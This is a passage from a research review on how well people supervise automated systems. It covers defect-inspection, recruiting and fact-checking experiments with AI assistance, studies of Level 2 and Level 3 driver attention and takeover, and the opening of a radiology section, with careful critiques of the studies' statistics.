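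The results of the games with a partner are no clearer. In the first experiment, participants stopped the circle in 82% of trials when alone and in 68% with Bobby, but Bobby also stopped some circles, which left participants fewer to stop. In the 2018 balloon task, about 10 of 30 balloons burst when people played alone, compared with 6 of 30 when the co-player could help. People felt less in control with a partner, but the pair did better, partly because the second player could act when the first did not.

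Berberian and colleagues left it to future research to test whether systems that give people a stronger sense of agency also improve performance. None of these experiments changed how responsible people felt and then counted the errors they caught in a later task.

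## Experiments on how carefully people check work done by machines

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek et al., 2023) measured vigilance using a robot set up to miss five defects in pictures of circuit boards.

### Looking without seeing

Students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and bad soldering. Each picture started out blurred, and the students moved a small window across it with the mouse to see one part sharply. This let Cymek and colleagues record how much of each board the students uncovered and how long they took.

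One group inspected the boards alone. The other group received boards that an industrial robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects. Panda appeared to photograph the boards but did not. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first 240 pictures, but only 19 of the 24 in the last 80. Of the five defects left unmarked for the second group, people working alone found 4.2 on average, while people working after the robot found 3.3.

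The people paired with the robot appeared to work as hard as the other group. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, sped up from about 19 seconds a picture to 11, and strongly agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search. A manager who checked their hours, their coverage or their own account of their work would have seen no difference. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They compare this to an earlier study in which most pilots looked at a cockpit display without noticing that the aircraft was in the wrong mode.

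The analysis included 42 people, enough to reliably detect only large differences between the groups. The p-value for the missed defects, 0.029, seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The formal comparisons of area and time also leave out the last 80 pictures, which were the only ones where the robot missed anything.

Adding the robot also left fewer defects for people to find. People working alone saw defects in about a quarter of the pictures, while those working after Panda went through 240 pictures in which the robot had missed nothing. This rarity could explain some of the defects they missed. Participants also had good reason to trust the robot, because it had made 72 correct marks in a row, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate at about 4%. It then missed 21% of the defects in the last block.

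### How a better machine could lead to worse decisions

Panda was nearly perfect until it suddenly failed. Dell'Acqua studied how people respond to machines of different quality, starting with a model of a recruiter who has to decide whether a candidate is good or bad. A machine gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. For good candidates, the score has the probability density *a* × *s*^(*a* − 1), and for bad ones *a* × (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1). The number *a* sets the machine's quality. At *a* = 1 the score is noise, and as *a* grows, good candidates score closer to 1 and bad ones closer to 0.

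If a share *p* of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score *s* is good is

P(good | *s*) = *p* × *s*^(*a* − 1) / [*p* × *s*^(*a* − 1) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1)].

The recruiter can follow the machine for free or investigate at a cost *C*. Investigating always reveals the truth, and a correct decision is worth 1. Investigating is therefore worthwhile only when the machine leaves enough doubt, with P(good | *s*) between *C* and 1 − *C*. A better machine leaves less doubt, so the recruiter investigates fewer candidates.

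Suppose that half of all candidates are good and that investigating one costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth. The model then gives these results:

| Accuracy of the machine alone | Candidates decided without investigation | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure noise) | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 90% | 0.7% |

Mistakes are most common with a machine that is good enough to discourage checking but not good enough to replace it. The recruiter isn't being careless, because their payoff, minus the effort of investigating, rises with every improvement in the machine. The employer, who cares only about correct decisions, does worse when an 85% machine replaces a 75% one. Like the checking rule, these results don't depend on diluted blame.

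The argument depends heavily on the assumption that investigating always reveals the truth. Under this assumption, even distrust is useful, because a recruiter who underrates the machine investigates more and so makes fewer mistakes. Dell'Acqua argues that the basic tension would remain if investigating only helped the recruiter find the truth, but how much the employer loses from a better machine would then depend on how good the recruiter is.

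### Recruiters with better and worse AI

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job. They had to judge candidates on mathematical ability alone. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each one had a right answer. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

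Some recruiters had no AI. The rest had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always, and their instructions gave its accuracy. They practised on 12 résumés with feedback and then judged 32 without it. The analysis covers the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Adding the estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI gives the following figures:

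| Assistance | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | about 100% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters were less accurate with the better AI than with the worse one. The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p was about 0.5). The conclusion rests on a ten-point score that rewards confidence in correct decisions and penalizes it in wrong ones. The average score without AI was 7.08. The worse AI raised it by 0.29 and the better one by 0.08, and the difference between the two had a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls. Recruiters with the worse AI may therefore have been better at judging when they were right, without being right noticeably more often.

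The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé with the worse AI than with the better one, although they didn't click on significantly more of the candidate's details. But those with the better AI took about as long as those with none. The difference therefore seems to come more from the worse AI slowing recruiters down than from the better one making them less careful. They may have needed time to work out what to do when they disagreed with the worse AI. The model doesn't predict this slowdown, since in the example above even a mediocre machine reduces the recruiter's effort.

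When the recruiters overruled the better AI, they also lost more correct decisions than they gained, which the model rules out. They were right 74% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had copied the AI. Even with an AI that they knew to be right more than 99% of the time, they got about 15% of candidates wrong. Extra effort does not reliably help a recruiter who is right 72% of the time unaided to find the mistakes of a machine that is right 85% of the time.

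The recruiters' experience seems to have mattered. Among those who reported considerable experience in hiring, the worse AI raised accuracy by about 3 points compared with no AI, and the better one by 1 point. Among the other recruiters, the worse AI raised it by 0.4 points and the better one by 2.5. These differences are too uncertain to support firm conclusions, but they fit Dell'Acqua's suggestion that keeping people engaged helps most when they have something to add.

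### Do AI predictions displace effort?

Agarwal and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether AI reduces human effort. They paid people online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of a larger prize. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true, and they told participants this.

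In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it 100% likely to be true than when the rating was 50%. This comparison overstates the AI's influence, because statements that are easy for the AI tend to be easy for people too.

The second stage avoided that problem by showing people the AI's predictions for some randomly chosen statements and hiding them for others. Participants consulted outside sources for 69% of statements and spent 48 seconds per statement when the predictions were hidden, compared with 63% and 45 seconds when they were shown. Seeing the predictions therefore reduced effort by only about a tenth. The time spent fell by about 7 seconds for statements that the AI rated above 75%, and by 1 second for those it rated between 25% and 75%.

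Participants lost little accuracy by making less effort when they saw the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants would have been right using only what they had found out themselves. Seeing the predictions lowered this rate by 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated below 25%. Participants' actual accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, because the AI's information increased it by more than the reduced effort lowered it.

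These results also bear on whether a better AI can make people less accurate. Participants were right about 62% of the time when the AI's prediction was 50%, 73% when it was 24%, and 79% when it was 81%. Accuracy plotted against the AI's prediction forms a curve that is lowest near the middle and rises towards both ends. Agarwal and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that this curve is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. If it is convex, a more informative AI cannot reduce average accuracy, because people gain at least as much from the predictions that become more extreme as they lose from any that become less so. For Dell'Acqua's result to hold here, people would have had to reduce their effort on confident predictions so much that the curve bent downwards there.

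Participants did have trouble with confident predictions, but for the opposite reason. When the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They were too sure of themselves, and 16% of the statements that they rated as definitely true were false. The best arrangement that Agarwal and colleagues found lets the AI decide such cases and leaves only the uncertain ones to people. They also projected how it would perform with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to web search:

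| Who decides | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Projected accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, for every statement | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People, for every statement, after seeing the AI's prediction | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | 74.9% | 86.7% |

The projection assumes that people would respond to the newer model's predictions just as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. If so, requiring a human to have the final say on every statement would lower accuracy by more than three points, because people would overrule the AI when they shouldn't, rather than accept its answers without checking.

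The participants were amateurs who learned the right answer after each statement. Overseers who rarely get feedback might lose more vigilance, or take longer to discover that the AI is better than they are.

### Calling the machine an employee

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues kept the work the same and changed only who had supposedly produced it. Human-resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The documents contained planted errors, and managers had 20 minutes to review as many of the five documents as they could. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that the author was Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

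Wiles and colleagues scored accuracy with a standard measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Recall is the share of planted errors that a manager flagged, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. A manager needs to do well on both to get a high score.

Of the 857 managers who took part, 813 passed an attention check. Among these 813, the "AI employee" label had no significant effect on accuracy, requests for further review or how accountable they held themselves. The accuracy score averaged 0.48 for all three labels.

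The striking results come from a subgroup. In an earlier survey of 1,261 managers, 23% had reported that their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The label made a large difference to these managers:

| Outcome in this subgroup | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
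| Accountability assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |
| Managers requesting further review | 50% | 72% |

The accountability figures come from a question that asked managers to divide 100 percentage points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI. One manager, interviewed separately, described the same shift. According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, this manager's organisation had named an AI agent Kevin, and people there responded to errors by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

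Managers may have requested more reviews because they needed them, not because they were shirking. Almost everyone asked for another reviewer when there was no penalty for doing so, so Wiles and colleagues added a version with stakes. Managers gained three tickets for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. In the subgroup, the "AI employee" label improved the match between managers' requests and their performance by about 17 percentage points. Managers who saw the label had done a worse job and were more likely to ask for help they needed. Whether more errors would reach customers then depends on how carefully the next person checks, and that person may be relying on the manager.

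### How far to trust the subgroup

The subgroup had only about 60 managers per label, if its share of the final sample matched its share of the survey. Wiles and colleagues tested whether the label affected these managers differently from the rest. The difference was significant at the 5% level for accuracy and at the 1% level for requests for review, but only at the 10% level for accountability.

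The more subgroups researchers examine, the more likely one of them is to show an effect by chance. The public registration of the experiment, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists neither the split by organisation chart nor accountability among its main outcomes, though the detailed analysis plan is not public and may include them. Wiles and colleagues do argue that the split should matter because "AI employee" is an empty phrase to managers whose company has none.

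The experiment also did not randomly assign managers to companies with AI agents on their charts. Those companies tended to be larger, and their managers less senior. The experiment can therefore show how these managers responded to a label, but not that putting an agent on the chart caused that response.

The accuracy scores also cover only 713 managers, because Wiles and colleagues left out those who submitted no reviewed documents or flagged no errors. The scores therefore exclude any manager who passes every document without flagging an error, which is the clearest case of nominal sign-off.

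These results come from a draft dated March 2026 and marked as preliminary. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that a version with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, came out in July. HCAMag describes the same finding, that error detection was about 16% lower in the subgroup and most managers were barely affected. Other accounts don't mention that most managers were barely affected. For example, BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises an article by members of the research team, states that managers "identified 18% fewer errors".

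The wording of the scenarios is a separate problem. Managers in the tool group read "you used an AI tool", which makes them the draft's author, while managers in the other groups were reviewing somebody else's work. People can reasonably accept more of the blame for errors in their own drafts, so part of the shift in accountability may reflect this difference in wording. Managers in the tool group had also "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, which could suggest a track record and justify a lighter check.

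The results for Alex, the human employee, partly answer this objection. Alex had also been on the team for six months and written the draft, yet the subgroup's accuracy was, if anything, about 5 points higher with Alex than with the tool. Reviewing a subordinate's work evidently doesn't make managers careless in general. But they may have trusted an AI subordinate more than a human one, especially if the agents at their own companies worked well.

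### Diluted responsibility or justified trust

The fact-checking and recruitment experiments can't show that responsibility was diluted. Agarwal and colleagues' main analyses include effort, accuracy and beliefs but no measure of responsibility. Dell'Acqua asked recruiters whether they "felt personally responsible for candidates' callback decisions" but did not report the answers. In both experiments, people knew how reliable the AI was, and they put in less effort when its advice was more reliable. Justified trust explains these results at least as well as diluted responsibility does.

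Cymek and colleagues asked participants to rate the statement "I felt responsible for the task". Both groups agreed with it, with no significant difference between them. This seems to count against diluted responsibility, because the people working after the robot missed more defects without feeling less responsible. The evidence is weak, however, since a moderate difference could go undetected in a sample of 42. People might also feel responsible for carrying out the search but not for a defect that the robot should have marked. Justified trust in the robot and the rarity of unmarked defects can each explain the additional misses without any change in responsibility.

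Only Wiles and colleagues found that responsibility and checking fell together. Justified trust explains the results in their subgroup less well. The label did not measurably raise these managers' confidence about signing off, and they asked for more reviews, which looks more like passing the job to somebody else. If they had checked less because they trusted ALEX-3, they should have felt more confident and seen less need for another reviewer.

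Even so, it is unclear whether shifting blame to the AI led managers to check badly or the reverse. Managers divided up the accountability after finishing their reviews, so those who had checked badly may have blamed the AI to excuse themselves. Another comparison in the same draft suggests that managers can hold the AI more accountable without checking its work less well. At companies with up to 1,000 employees, the "AI employee" label moved about 5.5 points of accountability onto the AI and took about 5.8 points off the manager, although the second figure is less certain. The label had almost no effect on these managers' accuracy or on their requests for further review.

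## Simulator, test-track and road studies of drivers supervising automation

The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work could decide for themselves how much of the accountability was theirs. Drivers have less choice, because traffic law treats one person in the car as the driver and gives that person duties. If overseers grow careless because nobody has made clear that they are responsible for the outcome, people who supervise a car's automation should be among the most careful.

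### The driver's duties at Level 2 and Level 3

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) divides driving automation into six levels, from manual driving at Level 0 to full autonomy at Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in unprompted when the car makes a mistake. At Level 3, the driver may look away while the system is on, but must take over when it issues a takeover request. According to *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals*, work on Level 3 more commonly deals with these requests and the driver's readiness to respond to them, whereas Level 2 requires continuous supervision.

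In law, a Level 2 driver is generally in the same position as the driver of an ordinary car. Germany's Road Traffic Act still counts a person using a Level 3 system as the driver. It lets them turn away from the traffic, but they must stay alert enough to take back control without delay when the system asks, or when obvious circumstances show that conditions no longer suit it. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, the car must normally give drivers ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before it starts to stop.

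A Level 3 driver does not have to watch the road but must still respond to takeover requests and obvious signs of trouble. If neither occurs before the car hits a stopped lorry, a driver who was reading email has not neglected a duty to watch, whereas a Level 2 driver doing the same has neglected the main task that the system leaves to a human.

### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation supervised a car that followed another one for half an hour on a Swedish test track. At the end of the drive, the lead car swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. Drivers could see the obstacle from a bend when they were 14 seconds away, but the lead car then hid it until they were about three seconds away.

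Researchers told the first 30 people that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it anyway. In this experiment, the car braked for the obstacle by itself, and only one driver took over the steering before it braked. Eleven of the 30 had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch during the drive, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

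Victor and colleagues then tried stronger instructions and reminders. Sixteen people read a short manual, which stressed that they were responsible for safety even with the automation on, and got a warning if they looked away for too long. Another 60 had half an hour of training, including a video in which the car fails to detect an obstacle and the driver has to brake or steer. All 60 got warnings for looking away, and half also got them for taking their hands off the wheel. This time the car did nothing to avoid the obstacle.

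| Instructions | Reminders | Drivers who hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Training | Eyes on the road | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The differences between these rows could easily be due to chance. In total, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. Of the nine who crashed despite the hands-on-wheel reminders, seven had their hands on the wheel.

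The reminders got drivers to look at the road more. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for those without. But many drivers who saw the obstacle expected the car to deal with it. One said, "I was almost on my way to steer", but had thought the car would steer away. On a seven-point scale, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. They gave these ratings afterwards, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021), a later analysis of the same 76 drivers, found that only those who reported high trust crashed, and that requiring hands on the wheel did not make drivers respond sooner.

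Victor and colleagues compare these crashes to badminton doubles partners each leaving the shuttlecock to the other. The drivers could feel fully responsible and still be wrong about who would act, like the listeners in the seizure experiment who assumed that somebody else was already helping.

Lapses of attention still played some part. Among the 60 trained drivers, about 6 of the 16 who crashed (38%) glanced away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with about 3 of the 44 who didn't crash (7%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The crashes of the other ten drivers are harder to attribute to where they were looking.

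None of the experiments included people driving manually, so they don't show how many would have hit the obstacle without automation. The test setting may also have diluted responsibility, because some drivers may have relied on the researchers as much as on the car. Two test leaders rode in the car, one as a backup safety driver, and some of the drivers who hit the bag said that a collision in a controlled test probably wouldn't have been dangerous.

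### When watching isn't enough

Some failures leave even a careful driver too little time to correct them. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people in a simulator supervised a Level 2 system that reached its limits in a bend, and all of them ended up in the oncoming lane. Drivers first had to put their hands back on the wheel, and their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. At 80 km/h, a car travels 26 to 39 metres in that time.

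The same people then experienced phantom braking, where the emergency system brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. They could have overridden it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 didn't. The researchers had given 16 of the 32 the kind of information found in a car manual, so at least nine people failed despite having it. The researchers conclude that the law's expectations of such drivers need rethinking. If a court blamed a driver for failing to do what nobody in the simulator managed, that driver would be in Elish's moral crumple zone.

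Drivers may also be less ready to take over steering when they haven't been doing it themselves. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that people normally use their gaze to guide their hands, and that automatic steering breaks this link. It cites an obstacle-avoidance experiment in which drivers using automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers. After taking over, they drove less steadily and had less time to spare before a collision. They had been watching the road but had lost some of the coordination needed to act on what they saw.

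### How attention changes over a month

In test-track studies, researchers watch drivers for an hour or two, and the drivers know it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead lent people cars for four weeks and filmed them driving.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, studied 29 people who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. They recorded how much of their highway driving time the drivers spent busy with a phone, the car's controls, food, grooming or other objects. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers analysed three groups separately. The table gives the percentage of driving time with these distractions.

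| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Between the updates | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in the two earlier groups were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the second half of the month they were more distracted with it, as one would expect if drivers grow complacent as they get used to a system. Drivers in the last group were distracted about a third of the time from the start.

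Some of these figures come from very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, the ten people between the updates used Pilot Assist for about 0.6 hours in total, so their 24.7% is roughly nine minutes of distraction.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but the study's raw figures for the whole month don't support this. Weighted by hours driven, only the last group was clearly more distracted with the system, at 32% of the time compared with 17% without it. The figures were about 11% with it and 14% without it for the group before the updates, and 11% and 12% for the group between the updates.

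Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. A driver may turn it on in order to eat a sandwich, in which case the wish to eat explains both the use of automation and the distraction. This could still be dangerous, but it would not mean that the system had gradually reduced the driver's attention.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. This result is not fully independent of the newer analysis, because it comes from an earlier analysis of the same ten people who drove before the updates. The behaviour was also uncommon. In the newer analysis, these drivers had both hands off for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist in weeks 3 and 4, and for 0.6% of their manual driving.

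*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* reports more reassuring results. It followed people for six to eight weeks and found no significant rise in fatigue or fidgeting when they used automation. They tended to take manual control when driving became demanding, which suggests that they were managing their attention rather than abandoning the task. But the system warned them more often the longer they used it.

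### Learning to satisfy the sensor

Carmakers try to keep Level 2 drivers attentive with alerts. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied a Tesla Model 3, in which a sensor in the steering wheel detected whether the driver was applying a slight turning force. If not, the display showed a message and a flashing light. If the driver still didn't respond, the car added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, for the rest of the trip.

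Fourteen people who had never used a system like Autopilot drove 12,161 miles with it over a month and triggered 3,858 alerts. From the first week to the fourth, alerts that stopped at the first stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that went further fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 over the month, so the decline may reflect that person's behavior more than that of drivers in general.

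Drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did something unpleasant. Around the first-stage alerts, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the display was 9 points higher. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. One Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said, "There's been a few times I forgot to do the nudging."

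The sensor measured attention poorly, both when it triggered alerts and when it cleared them. In about half of the first-stage alerts, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. In 3% of all alerts, the driver stopped the alert by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The alerts also drew drivers' eyes from the road to the display. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage alert and only 56% of the time during it. For a driver who has learned the timing, nudging the wheel is a nominal sign-off, which shows that somebody is there but not that they would notice a hazard.

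Mueller and colleagues analysed only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after each one, so their figures don't show how attention changed during the rest of the driving. The study also had no group that drove without alerts, and the drivers might have become even less attentive without them.

Cameras that track a driver's gaze are an obvious improvement on a torque sensor. In 2024, IIHS rated 14 Level 2 systems on how well they keep drivers engaged, and only one earned an acceptable rating. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many of the systems don't adequately monitor whether drivers are looking at the road or ready to take control. The Volvo experiments suggest what better monitoring could achieve. When Victor and colleagues first tested their warnings, a person in the back seat triggered them while watching video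 of the driver's face. Nobody in that experiment looked away for more than eight seconds, yet almost a third still hit the bag. Good monitoring can get drivers to look at the road, but it doesn't correct their expectations of what the car will do.

Another approach is to give drivers something to do, and some cars let them make small steering corrections without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which owners of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey did not measure how people actually drove, and careful drivers may prefer such cars.

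### What drivers think they may do

Drivers may not have understood that they must watch the road, even if the law is clear. CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving* reports that regular users of three Level 2 systems told IIHS they were more likely to eat, text or do other unrelated things when using the system than when driving unassisted. In the same survey, 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPilot Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. These differences could come from how the systems work, how companies market them or who buys the cars, but not from the driver's legal duty, because all three systems require the driver to supervise.

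Mueller and colleagues cite survey research in which drivers believed such activities were safer with the system on than in manual driving. People who believe this may not think they are neglecting a duty. They think the car has made the activity safe enough, which is a judgement about risk that could be right or wrong.

Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports that transport specialists ranked misuse of driver-assistance systems and distraction by in-car features above mechanical problems as risks to road safety. The survey collected opinions and doesn't measure how many crashes misuse causes.

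The crash record is more informative. According to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, front crash prevention has cut front-to-rear crashes by half. Jessica Jermakian, who leads vehicle research at IIHS, told Motor1 that the institute's data show no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Less attentive driving may have cancelled out a benefit from these systems, or they may have had little benefit to begin with. Front crash prevention has the advantage of stepping in when the driver fails, whereas lane centring depends on the driver to catch its failures.

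### Taking over at Level 3

Studies of Level 3 automation usually measure takeover time, which runs from the car's request to the driver's first action. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Some of the studies also involved Level 2 systems.

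Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something that occupied their eyes, and when the takeover request was only visual or there was none. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. This effect of practice makes the results harder to apply to real roads, where a critical takeover could be a driver's first in months. Takeover times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so a carmaker that plans for the average driver would leave the slowest drivers with far too little time.

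Zhang and colleagues also distinguish being able to take over from being motivated to do so quickly. A driver with ten seconds and an empty road ahead may finish typing a word before taking over. A long takeover time can therefore reflect a sensible decision to wait, or a slow or careless driver.

A short takeover time does not necessarily mean that the driver took over safely. In a simulator experiment, *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with less time acted sooner, but they checked their mirrors less and relied more on the brakes. Similarly, a driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into an occupied lane has a shorter takeover time than one who looks first.

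These studies provide little evidence about vigilance, because the car has already detected a problem and alerted the driver. A Level 2 driver often gets no such alert. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* modelled its tests on two crashes in which Level 2 cars gave no warning or takeover prompt before the collision. An approval prompt for an AI agent falls between these cases, because it indicates when the overseer should look but not whether anything is wrong.

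### The market moves back towards supervision

Few drivers have had the chance to use Level 3, and for now fewer new cars offer it. Mercedes and BMW withdrew it from new models in early 2026, citing high costs and weak demand. Neither company gave drivers failing to take over as a reason, so the withdrawals are not evidence that people are bad at taking over.

Mercedes is now expanding a system that drivers must supervise. It planned to start offering MB.Drive Assist Pro, which provides point-to-point driver assistance, in some Californian cities in December 2026 (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). Other carmakers still intend to let drivers look away from the road. General Motors will start with an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has started Level 3 tests in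 Hefei, China, and aims for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

For the next year or two, then, most drivers of new automated cars will have the job that people find harder to do well, which is watching a system that rarely needs them. As the system gets better at driving from door to door, drivers will have to step in less often and will have fewer reminders of why they are watching.

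### Does legal responsibility keep drivers attentive?

Level 2 drivers are clearly legally responsible for what the car does, yet a substantial number of them look away, handle their phones or wait for the car to avoid an obstacle. Being responsible may still make them more attentive, but nobody knows how the same people would behave in the same car if the manufacturer took all the blame.

Comparing Level 2 with Level 3 can't settle whether lighter responsibility makes drivers negligent. The rules allow a Level 3 driver to watch a film, so less attention at Level 3 would not be evidence of negligence. The cars also differ in what they can handle and in whether they prompt the driver to take over.

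A better experiment would vary only who drivers believe will be liable for a crash, and count how many avoid a hazard that the car misses. Researchers have run few, if any, experiments like this. Victor and colleagues stressed the driver's responsibility in their later experiments, but they also changed the warnings, the training and the car's behaviour. In the month-long Volvo study, the two earlier groups heard about the system's limitations before they started, while the last group heard mainly about its benefits. The last group was much more distracted in the first two weeks. What those drivers heard may have contributed, but they also had newer software and did far more highway driving.

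Legal responsibility might have little effect partly because its consequences are so remote. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 39 million kilometres of driving. At 15,000 kilometres a year, a driver could expect one such crash in about 2,600 years. Minor crashes are more common, but on any given trip a driver who looks away will almost certainly not crash. In terms of the checking rule, drivers may expect to bear a large share of the loss, *s*, and still not look because the chance that the car is making a mistake, *p*, seems close to zero. A lockout is a trivial punishment by comparison, but it comes within a minute. This would explain why the Tesla drivers adapted so closely to the alerts while attending less to the road.

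Trust that seemed justified at the time explains much of the rest. The Volvo test car had followed the road and kept its distance for half an hour, and several drivers said they trusted it because it drove smoothly. They wrongly inferred that a car that is good at following another car must also be good at avoiding garbage bags.

Fatigue contributed too. Three of the 30 drivers in the first Volvo experiment reported extreme sleepiness within 30 minutes. Other drivers may not realise that they are supposed to be supervising. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* lists confusion about which mode a car is in and what its system can do among the common problems with Level 2. Drivers confused in this way could neglect their duties even if they took them seriously.

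None of the driving studies described here reports both a direct measure of how responsible drivers felt and a measure of how well they caught the car's mistakes. The closest evidence of diluted responsibility comes from the interviews after the garbage-bag crashes. Two of the five people who hit the bag in the second Volvo experiment said they expected and required the technology to handle such a situation, and that otherwise the car wasn't ready for use. They had read in the manual that safety was their responsibility, but they apparently thought the people who built the car shared it.

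## Reader studies and screening trials in radiology

Radiology studies can compare the same people working with and without automation, which the Volvo experiments did not do. Researchers can show radiologists a set of scans, show them the same scans weeks later with an AI's opinion attached, and count the cancers they find each time.

In a reader study, radiologists read old images for which the researchers already know the right answers. In a screening trial, radiologists read new images from patients, some with AI and some without, and the researchers follow what happens to them.

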